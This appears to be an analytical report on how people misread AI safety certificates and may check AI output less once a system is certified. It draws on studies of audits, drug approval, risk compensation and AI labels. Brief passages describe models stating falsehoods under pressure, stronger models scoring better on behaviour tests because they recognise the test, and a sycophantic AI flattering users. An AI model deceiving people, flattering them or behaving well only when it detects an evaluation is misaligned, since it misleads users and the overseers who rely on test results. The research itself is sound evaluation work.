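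The misreading probably affected fewer decisions than these numbers suggest. When the Google researchers asked people how they had judged the shop, only 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it, and most people went by the look and content of the page. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The shop was imaginary, and people may think harder about a padlock when answering survey questions about trust.

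Google redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016 because users misunderstood it, then replaced it with the tune icon in Chrome 117, released in 2023. By then more than 95% of pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, as Help Net Security reports, and so did nearly all phishing sites. People had better reason to trust the padlock in the 1990s, when encryption was expensive and difficult to set up and a site that had it was more likely to be a real bank or shop. Once encryption became cheap, fraudsters adopted it too. The padlock's technical meaning had not changed, but it had become nearly useless for telling honest sites from dishonest ones. The same could happen to an AI certificate that starts out rare and demanding and then becomes easy to get.

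### Drug approval and the audit expectation gap

The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use. The company may have compared the drug only with a placebo, so approval does not mean that the drug works better than older ones, or even that it works very well. In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin ran an online randomised trial with about 3,000 people and found that short explanations of these limits led to better choices between drugs. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of participants thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

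In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, a study of views on American cancer drug approvals, many participants correctly took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant that a drug "helps most people" or was better than the usual treatment, and a few expected little from approved drugs.

Accountants have argued about this problem for half a century. Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view and are free of errors large enough to matter. They do not certify that the company is well run or will survive. In 1974 Carl Liggio, a lawyer for the accounting firm Arthur Young, used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what accountants and readers of accounts expect an audit to achieve.

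ACCA, an accountants' body, surveyed 1,000 people in each of 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% chose the correct description of an auditor's role, and in the UK only 25% did. The question was hard, because one of the wrong answers differed mainly in saying that the auditor "verifies" the accounts instead of giving an opinion on them. It is more revealing that 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly. The share reached 75% in Malaysia, while most people in Canada and New Zealand disagreed. The Accountant reports that 34% of people in the same survey expected auditors always to detect and report fraud.

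ACCA distinguishes the public's mistakes about what auditors do from auditors falling short of their own standards and from the public wanting more than those standards require. It admits that some accountants may have blamed the public's ignorance to resist change. AI certifiers could do the same. A patient who assumes that a "safety-certified" assistant never leaves out a follow-up appointment misunderstands the certificate, but the hospital should still check for such omissions.

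### Halo effects and other reasons for the misreading

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality leads a person to think well of other qualities they have not examined. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings agreed too closely for such different qualities, suggesting that each officer's overall opinion of a man had influenced them all. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview in which the same lecturer acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version tended to like his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students generally did not realise that their overall liking had affected these judgements.

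A certificate might cover only the accuracy of an assistant's doses, but people may assume that its letters are complete too. They may also replace a hard question, such as whether the assistant is safe on their own ward, with the easier one of whether it has a certificate. And when a seller mentions a certificate, listeners tend to assume it is relevant, because people usually mention things for a reason.

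Some trust beyond what a certificate covers is reasonable. A firm that gets doses right may also take more care over appointments, so a certificate for doses is weak evidence about appointments too. A halo effect is a mistake only when people infer more than the link between the two supports, and surveys of beliefs rarely measure how strong that link is.

An experiment on audit reports gives better evidence of something like a halo effect. Asare and Wright (2012), in *Investors', Auditors', and Lenders' Understanding of the Message*, gave auditors, bankers and non-professional investors background information on a fictional company that had received a standard, clean audit report. The report made the bankers and investors more confident than the auditors that the company was well managed, was a sound investment and would meet its strategic goals, none of which auditors examine directly. Disagreements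 about the technical terms did not explain the difference, so a glossary would probably not have removed it.

### Whether professionals read a pass better

The bankers in that experiment are a reason not to assume that professional buyers avoid this mistake. They understood several technical terms more as the auditors did than as the private investors did, but the group that included them still drew too much comfort from the report. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report*, held focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, private investors and auditors. Users valued audits but did not read the whole report, and even the auditors were unclear about how much assurance it was supposed to give.

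Doctors are a closer match for a hospital buying AI, since they choose products for other people partly because a regulator has passed them. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) surveyed 692 American internists and specialists, 60% of those they contacted, for *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards*. They found that 85% of the doctors knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But 73% wrongly thought it also meant that the drug was as effective as others for the same condition, and 70% wrongly thought it required a result both statistically significant and clinically important. Only nine of the 675 who answered all three questions got them all right.

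The doctors also had trouble with "breakthrough therapy", a label that the FDA can give a drug on preliminary evidence. When asked to choose between two imaginary drugs that both met the legal definition, 94% preferred the one with the label. This result is weaker than it looks, because the description of the other drug said that nobody had shown it to improve survival or symptoms. The doctors saw the limits of one drug and only the label of the other, which is similar to what happens when one supplier discloses more than its rival.

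In another part of the survey, the same researchers randomly gave doctors different versions of a press release about an imaginary lung cancer drug. Of those who read only the facts, 64% believed that the drug improved survival, as did 63% of those who also saw the word "breakthrough". The label thus made almost no difference to doctors who could see the evidence, though many of them misread that evidence. Adding a warning that the effect on survival was unknown lowered belief in a survival benefit to 50%, but did little to change what doctors planned to do. Of those who read the warning, 89% would still have suggested the drug to suitable patients, compared with 93% of those who read only the facts.

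Pharmacists did somewhat better. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% knew that benefits had to outweigh harms, and 58% knew that approval did not mean a drug was as effective as competing drugs. However, 83% misunderstood what kind of results approval requires. Fewer than 10% of the pharmacists who received the survey answered it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

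Expertise therefore seems to help people understand what a pass mainly means, but it doesn't seem to stop them from assuming it means more. A pharmacist who knows drugs well can still be wrong about the rules for approving them, and a hospital's IT director may know a lot about software but very little about AI certification.

### What people think an AI certificate means

Research on how people read AI certificates is newer and mostly involves small groups. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026, is based on interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users treated certification as a clear sign that a system could be trusted, while the experts were more sceptical and based their trust on how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups wanted monitoring to continue after certification, but the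 lay users favoured annual reviews and the experts wanted a new check after each update. An annual review would seem natural to somebody who thinks of AI as a product that stays much the same between inspections, like a boiler.

Both groups also preferred independent or government certifiers, and only one lay user supported private companies. Private companies issue many of the AI certificates now on sale, so some people who see the word "certified" may imagine a more neutral issuer than the real one. With 15 people in each group, the study can show how people reason about certificates but not how common each view is.

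Other evidence suggests that people do not always read a certificate as covering the whole product. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the AI performed were harder to address. If people had read the labels as covering the whole product, both kinds of worry should have eased about equally. Findings are also mixed on whether AI labels raise trust at all.

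Management-system certificates are especially easy to misread because they concern the company, while the customer is usually thinking about the product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify management systems, forbids clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that implies the product itself conforms. This rule is clear for a box of syringes but harder to apply to software, which has no packaging. The firm in the invented example could truthfully write "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" at the top of the web page where it sells its assistant. If the hospital's form asks whether the product "meets a recognised AI safety standard", the salesperson may then tick yes, even though the auditor never made that claim.

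The firm gains from the confusion because an audit of its procedures can cost less than testing each version of each product, and one certificate can help sell all of them. Buyers have also had few alternatives. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports an expert group's call for further work so that certification can cover more than a company's AI management system. BSI's new schemes for biometrics and language models partly meet that need.

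### Safetywashing

Developers can similarly read too much into benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general capability. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

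Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and some tests of moral knowledge. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a stronger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Scores on other benchmarks, such as tests of whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules, correlated much less with capability.

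A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something useful. An assistant that knows more pharmacology will probably write fewer wrong doses, and patients benefit whether or not anybody calls this safety work. This correlation matters when a buyer takes a higher score as evidence that the developer has also dealt with problems that greater capability does not fix, such as a model deceiving its users.

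The models in that study are now several generations old, and safety testing has changed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believed and then pressuring it to state something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. General capability cannot inflate results on tests for dangerous abilities, because a stronger model is less likely to pass them. In tests of behaviour, however, a stronger model may score better because it is better at recognising the test, so a buyer cannot assume that a model with a better score will behave better in use.

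### A pass as a first filter

Defenders of certification can reply that professional buyers know these limits and use a pass only to draw up a shortlist, which they then examine properly. This would be sensible. In the earlier example, a test that covered only half of all defects still cut the chance of buying a defective system from 10% to 6.6%, so a hospital with 30 bids and only one pharmacist available to review them could reasonably start with the certified systems.

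Some evidence suggests that experts do think this way. The experts in the CHI study asked how rigorous the certification had been, and the doctors who could read the facts about a lung cancer drug largely ignored its label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, labels that graded models on accuracy and energy use, like the labels on washing machines. One software developer thought such a label was perfect "for the first entry", to see which model to start with.

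Another developer in the same study, who had rated his own AI skills at the highest level, liked the label because "it helps me to land on a decision immediately". Two remarks cannot show which habit is more common, and these labels concerned efficiency more than safety. They do show that the same label can lead one expert to start searching and another to stop. Fischer and colleagues point to a theory of persuasion in which a label can either be a quick cue that saves people from thinking further or prompt them to compare models more carefully.

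None of these studies followed a real AI purchase from shortlist to contract, so the claim that experts use a pass only as a filter is plausible but largely untested. It also depends on somebody having the time and skill for the second round. A filter becomes less useful as certificates spread. If all 30 bidders have one, the hospital's form rules out none of them, and the pharmacist still has 30 systems to examine.

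## Whether people take more risk once they feel protected

A buyer can read a certificate correctly and still take less care because of it. If a certified assistant really makes fewer mistakes, the people who check its work may check it less carefully, which would undo some of the safety gain. Taking less care because one feels better protected is called risk compensation, and most research on it is about road safety.

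### Peltzman and the price of fast driving

In 1938, before risk compensation had a name, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative safety margin. Vrolix (2006) reviews later work in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*.

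In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman turned the idea into a model. Drivers want to survive, but they also want what Peltzman called driving intensity, such as speed and thrills, which raises their chance of dying. A safer car makes intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it. They may well end up safer than before, but less so than the engineers predicted. The model gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

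Peltzman then tested the model on the safety features that the American government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Using data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman projected the death rate from the years before the rules and compared the projection with the actual rate. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians.

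The projection is the weak point, because any error in it looks like a change in how people drove. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. Peltzman himself used softer wording in his December 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". In 1984 Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and truck traffic. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved in cars.

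The strong form of the theory, in which behaviour cancels the whole safety gain, comes from the psychologist Gerald Wilde, who called it risk homeostasis. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes it as a control loop, like a thermostat. In this theory, people have a target level of risk. When they perceive less risk than that, they take more until the gap closes, so only a measure that changes the target has a lasting effect.

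Supporters cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply while the roads felt strange and returned to their old level within about a year. That shows that people take more care when they feel endangered, but not that they offset a real improvement in safety by taking more risk. Critics also object that Wilde never explained how to measure the target level of risk, so a supporter can explain any lasting improvement by supposing that the target moved.

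### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts allow a cleaner test because they protect only the people inside the car. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) looked for such a rise in data from all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., between 1983 and 1997, when nearly every state passed a belt law.

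Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. A 10% rise in belt use, say from 50% of drivers to 55%, was associated with about 1.3% fewer deaths in cars and no significant change in deaths outside them. A simpler comparison seems to support Peltzman, because more people outside cars died where more drivers wore belts. But it also implies that belts kill the people wearing them, and the likely reason for both results is that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous.

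The figure for people outside cars is imprecise, and a rise of about 2% in their deaths would still fit the data. But about 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them, so even then belts would have prevented more than four times as many deaths as they caused.

Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Part of the gap could be due to drivers taking more risk when belted, but it could also be because drivers who obey a belt law may be more cautious and less likely to crash anyway.

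Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four alternative versions showed more deaths outside cars after states tightened an existing law.

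Other studies found clearer evidence of compensation. After Britain's belt law of 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists, though they would not rule out other causes. In a Dutch experiment, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster on a motorway when the researcher made them wear one. Belts therefore probably make some drivers less careful, but the national figures make it unlikely that this effect is large enough to cancel the benefit.

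### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking in a hard stop, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich study in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. Random assignment matters because careful drivers might otherwise choose the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving in 1985 and 1986.

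Taxis with the new brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, who relies partly on Wilde's account, their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This is the best evidence that such compensation can cancel the entire safety benefit, but it comes from one city's taxis, and a study of that size could miss a modest benefit.

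Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the airport route in Oslo for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Taxis with anti-lock brakes drove an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them.

Ordinary drivers may differ from taxi drivers, who have a financial reason to hurry and use their brakes all day. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) recorded speeds and nearly 10,000 number plates from bridges over Ohio highways, then looked up each car's brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating in real traffic. That conclusion is too broad, because they measured speed on open highways but did not measure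 following distance, which is what changed in Oslo.

Mazzae and colleagues also report a survey in which 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In a test-track experiment they describe, drivers who had heard an explanation of the brakes and practised emergency stops drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes, but those who had only heard the explanation did not. The experimenters still thought that knowing about the brakes mattered more than practising with them.

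Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance behind the car in front, is closer to an AI assistant because it does part of the job and leaves a person to catch its failures. In one small experiment that Vrolix describes, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. In another, 18 drivers watched for the brake lights of the car ahead, and they reacted in time about a third less often when using the system. These drivers may have stopped watching closely without deciding to take more risk.

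### Bicycle helmets

The strongest evidence against risk compensation comes from studies of bicycle helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviews 23 studies that compared helmet use with some measure of risk. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

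Most of these studies could not test the theory directly. Someone who always wears a helmet is probably careful in other ways, so comparing wearers with non-wearers may hide any compensation. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists*, a study from Taiwan, has the same problem. It found that riders without helmets were more often drunk or unlicensed, but helmet use may not be the reason.

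Only three of the 23 studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three against the theory. In one, regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets. The reviewers don't count this as support because the theory is about people who put a helmet on and then take more risk. That reasoning is sound for new helmet users, but some people would call it compensation if regular users are willing to ride faster with a helmet than without one.

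Both studies supporting the idea that people take more risk once they feel protected came from one British laboratory. In Gamble and Walker (2016), *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon, where a helmet could not help them. The other study measured how closely drivers passed a cyclist, so it concerned the drivers' behavior rather than the cyclist's.

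The reviewers searched for studies in May 2017 and added a few later papers. More recent work has not settled the question. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 Israeli paper, cites a newer study in which cyclists who said they always wore helmets took risks more often. During the pandemic, researchers tested the same idea on face masks. They found that people stood closer to someone wearing one, but concluded that risk compensation was at best partial (*People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial*).

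### When people compensate, and whether a certificate qualifies

In a lecture in 2000, Hedlund surveyed the conflicting evidence and proposed four conditions for risk compensation. People have to notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and be free to do so. These conditions fit the findings fairly well. A taxi driver feels the brakes working and gains from a quicker trip, whereas a cyclist gets no such feedback from a helmet until a crash.

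In the example of the discharge-letter assistant, the hospital's purchasing staff will notice a certificate because it is an item on their form. The doctors may never hear of it, just as many drivers did not know what brakes they had. But doctors do notice the letters, and at a failure rate of 0.3%, a doctor who signs ten a day will see a wrong drug or dose about once in 33 working days. If certification cuts failures by 30%, that becomes about once in 48 days. Doctors may relax more because of these long runs of correct letters than because of the certificate itself.

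A certificate affects people if it changes how likely they think a mistake is or who they expect to be blamed for it. Doctors who sign letters in their own names may feel no safer, but a hospital manager will probably feel safer because they can show the certificate to an insurer after an accident.

Both groups have a motive to check less. Reading letters takes time every day, while the errors it prevents are rare. A hospital that cancels its own tests frees a pharmacist for other work immediately.

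Doctors and hospital managers differ mostly in how free they are to take more risk once they feel protected. Doctors can sign letters without reading them, but the hospital can limit this by rechecking a sample of signed letters. Managers can cut the hospital's testing unless a regulator, insurer or contract requires it, so they are more likely than doctors to take more risk at first.

Vrolix also reports a suggestion that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less serious. An AI certificate is supposed to mean fewer failures, so it is more like anti-lock brakes than airbags. The findings on airbags are inconsistent. The Oslo researchers found that drivers compensated less for airbags than for anti-lock brakes, but in an American study, relative injury claims rose for 16 of 21 car models after airbags became standard.

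### The person who relaxes is often not the person harmed

Most drivers limit how much they speed because they could die in a crash, but when a doctor stops reading discharge letters, it is the patient who may get the wrong dose. Wilde's thermostat has no obvious equivalent here, because the doctor's sense of personal danger hardly changes. Economists would call this moral hazard, which arises when one party has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. Insurance is the usual example.

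Pedestrian and cyclist deaths are therefore a better guide to AI than driver deaths, and the best American estimates show little or no increase in them. The comparison is imperfect, because a driver who kills a pedestrian can also be injured or prosecuted. Patients are also less able to protect themselves than pedestrians, who can step back from a fast car, because patients cannot see that their doctor has stopped checking the AI's output.

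Doctors, however, have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences, and most of them probably care more about a patient than a driver does about a stranger on the pavement. People have one less reason to stay careful when someone else would be harmed, but we can't tell from road studies how well duty and liability make up for that.

### How much checking a certificate can afford to displace

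Suppose certification cuts the number of failures by a share r, and that checkers catch a share c0 of failures beforehand and c1 afterwards. Patients are harmed only by the failures that nobody catches. If each of those does the same average harm, then:

Harm after certification ÷ harm before = (1 − r) × (1 − c1) / (1 − c0)

If people do not compensate by taking more risk, the ratio is 1 − r. If they compensate partially, it falls between 1 − r and 1. The strong form of the theory predicts a ratio of exactly 1. A ratio above 1 means patients are worse off than before certification.

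If doctors catch 60% of the 600 wrong letters a month in the earlier example, 240 reach patients. If certification then cuts failures by 30%, to 420, but doctors relax and catch only 40%, 252 reach patients. Harm rises by 5% even though the assistant makes fewer errors.

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the break-even catch rate, 1 − (1 − c0) / (1 − r). In this example it is about 43%, so the certificate does more harm than good if doctors' catch rate falls from 60% to below that level.

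| Catch rate before | Break-even if failures fall 10% | Break-even if failures fall 30% | Break-even if failures fall 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22% | 0% | Harm falls even with no checking |
| 60% | 56% | 43% | 20% |
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 80% |

The more errors checkers catch, the less their checking can slip before it cancels the benefit of a safer system. If doctors go from catching 90% of a system's errors to catching 86%, the share they miss rises from 10% to 14%, which is roughly enough to cancel a 30% cut in errors. If they caught 30% or less to begin with, the same cut cannot leave patients worse off, even if the doctors stop checking altogether.

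A certificate does not change the assistant, so the cut in failures, r, has to come from fixes the firm made in order to pass, or from the hospital choosing a better product than it otherwise would have. If neither happened, r is zero and any drop in the catch rate adds to the harm.

The catch rate can also fall when doctors read as carefully as before, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the 600 wrong letters contain obvious errors, of which doctors catch 90%, and half contain subtle ones, of which they catch 30%, for an overall rate of 60%. If the firm passes by eliminating 180 of the letters with obvious errors, equally careful doctors will catch only 47% of the wrong letters that remain. The 30% cut in wrong letters then reduces the number reaching patients by only 7.5%, from 240 to 222, without any risk compensation.

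The formula also assumes that the hospital keeps using the assistant for the same work. Drivers can compensate by going out in worse weather, and a hospital might extend a certified assistant to its children's wards, where nobody has measured r. Even on the original wards, the hospital cannot calculate its break-even point unless it measured how many errors its doctors caught before certification.

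## What users and deploying organisations do after an AI system passes

Researchers have shown members of the public an AI system with or without a certificate, and have asked hospitals whether they test the models they buy. Hardly any have counted the errors people catch before and after they hear that an AI system has a certificate.

### Experiments with certificates and seals

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the experiment closest to the hospital's problem. In it, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestation, and the researchers varied whether the AI had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before anyone had used the AI, people who saw a certificate gave it an average trust rating of 3.53, against 3.19 among those who saw none. Their vigilance was about 5% lower, at 3.67 against 3.87. Both differences fit the substitution hypothesis, but the difference in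 vigilance is small and reflects only how watchful people expected to be.

Once people had used the AI, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. But when a certified AI performed badly, the certificate lowered trust indirectly, because people felt more let down than they did by an equally bad uncertified one.

When the AI in the experiment was unreliable, people who had seen a certificate followed its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance. But the measure, relative AI reliance, counts only cases in which a person's own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, so someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would get a perfect score. Doctors who check discharge letters need to reject the AI's output when it is wrong, and a rise in this measure is no evidence that a certificate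 helps them do that.

The fading of the effect is reassuring only where people can see how well a system works. Participants could evidently tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one after a short session. Doctors using the discharge-letter assistant would encounter errors weeks apart and notice them only by reading carefully, so the initial drop in vigilance could last much longer than it did in the experiment.

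Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, found almost no effect even at the start. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Three groups got an AI adviser called FinBot. The first read nothing about its quality, the second read that the German inspection body TÜV had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it functioned correctly. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

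Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Average investments rose slightly, from about €51,700 with no information to €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than with no information, which Tausch and colleagues treat as a hint that assurance might affect people's behaviour without affecting what they say. That is possible, but many people chose round sums, so the median can shift a lot when a few of them move from one round sum to the next.

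The effect on investments was not statistically significant, but the amounts varied so widely that the certificate could still have raised the average by about €10,000 or lowered it by about €5,000. The trust ratings are more precise and are compatible with a rise of at most about 0.1 points, compared with 0.34 in the bacteria experiment. If the two scales are comparable, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the experiments.

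The certificate and the proof changed only how well people felt they understood how FinBot worked and what its limits were. The average rating was 2.95 with no information, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, and only the difference between the proof and no information was statistically significant. The participants had learnt almost nothing about how FinBot chose investments, so much of this understanding was probably an illusion. A doctor who feels sure they know which mistakes an assistant makes may look only for those, though the experiment did not test this.

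FinBot's results had a far larger effect. The researchers told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, and mentioned market conditions as one of the reasons. FinBot scored 4.91 out of 7 for dependability among participants told of a gain and 3.42 among those told of a loss. Tausch and colleagues point out that the proof should have had the larger effect, because it doesn't depend on luck, while a single investment result depends on it heavily.

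*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, in three studies. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to screen applications, and some saw a "trustworthy AI" label. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the AI's competence by about one point and intention to use such systems by slightly more. The second study, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The plain label raised trust in competence by 2.1 points and the detailed one by 2.6. Both studies recruited participants through social media and direct messages, and many participants were students.

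For the third study, the researchers recruited 846 people to match the British population by age, sex and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in competence by 0.8 points, from 4.27 to 5.06, and intention to use from 3.40 to 4.04. The effect is still clear but less than a third as large as in the second study. The third study is the better guide to the general public.

None of these participants had any AI decisions to check. A job applicant is subject to the AI's decision but doesn't review it. The studies therefore show that a label makes people more willing to accept a system, but not whether a recruiter at the company would check MyJob's rejections less carefully.

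### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the comparison group knew. In the third study on MyJob, the researchers told everyone that some AI systems had a certification label, and they told people who saw an unlabelled system that it had not received one. The comparison group in the FinBot experiment read nothing about certification, so they had no reason to notice that a certificate was missing. Most real buyers today are in the same position as the FinBot group, but they will be in the position of the MyJob group if certificates become common.

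The third study also showed that a certificate on one product can make an uncertified product seem less competent. People who rated a certified system and an uncertified one gave the uncertified system 3.92 for competence, while people who saw no certificates gave it 4.21. If lower trust leads to closer checking, certification could increase scrutiny of uncertified products while reducing it for certified ones. This would fit the version of the complement hypothesis in which effort moves to riskier systems, if the uncertified systems are in fact riskier. But a good product from a small firm that cannot afford an audit would also get the extra scrutiny.

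The wording of the certificates also differed. FinBot's certificate came with a plain statement that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, while MyJob's label came with an account of an expert panel that had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. The disclaimer can be only part of the reason FinBot's certificate did not raise trust, because the group that read about the mathematical proof was explicitly promised correct functioning and still trusted FinBot no more than the others did.

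People may instead be responding to the issuer. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Some people Fischer and colleagues interviewed about AI labels wanted a central authority to issue them. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general. The FinBot experiment also found no effect even though it used TÜV, which Germans know well from car inspections. A seal may work only if people trust its issuer, and recognising the issuer does not seem to be enough.

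Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people understood seals for mathematical verification least but wanted verification most. People who don't understand such a seal can hardly learn from it what was proved. It would have to influence them through a general impression that experts have dealt with the matter, and they can't tell from that impression which checks remain.

Tausch and colleagues cite research on website seals which found that a seal helps a site people are unsure about but adds nothing once they already trust it enough. The same could apply to AI, in which case certificates would most affect the reputations of unknown firms, about which buyers have the least other information.

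The evidence is mixed on whether labels raise trust more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues, whose survey was representative of the population by census criteria, found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, but more in high-stakes ones. De Almeida and colleagues borrowed scenarios from that work for their third study and found no such difference between recommending music and screening job applications. Their estimate rules out a very large difference but not a modest one. The stakes were also hypothetical, and participants rated the personal consequences of the job-screening system at only 4.3 out of 7 on average, which is probably lower than someone waiting to hear about a real job would rate them.

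Most of these studies measured what people said about trust, which can change without their behaviour changing. The clearest demonstration, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested warnings instead of certificates. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one inclined to agree with them and flatter them. Some first saw a notice that the AI was sycophantic, and others saw the notice with a description of the effects this could have. Both versions lowered moral trust in the AI by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But they had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.

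If a notice can lower trust without making people more resistant to bad advice, a certificate might also raise trust without making people less careful. In the FinBot experiment, differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. Trust ratings are therefore useful, but researchers who want to know how much people check need to measure that directly.

### When people know how good the AI is

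In some experiments, researchers tell people directly how accurate an AI is, without using a certificate. These experiments are useful here because a certificate is supposed to affect people through their beliefs about quality.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Some worked without AI, and others received recommendations from either a more accurate or a less accurate AI and knew which. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed its recommendations more automatically. They also made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI, who stayed alert and learnt when to overrule it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

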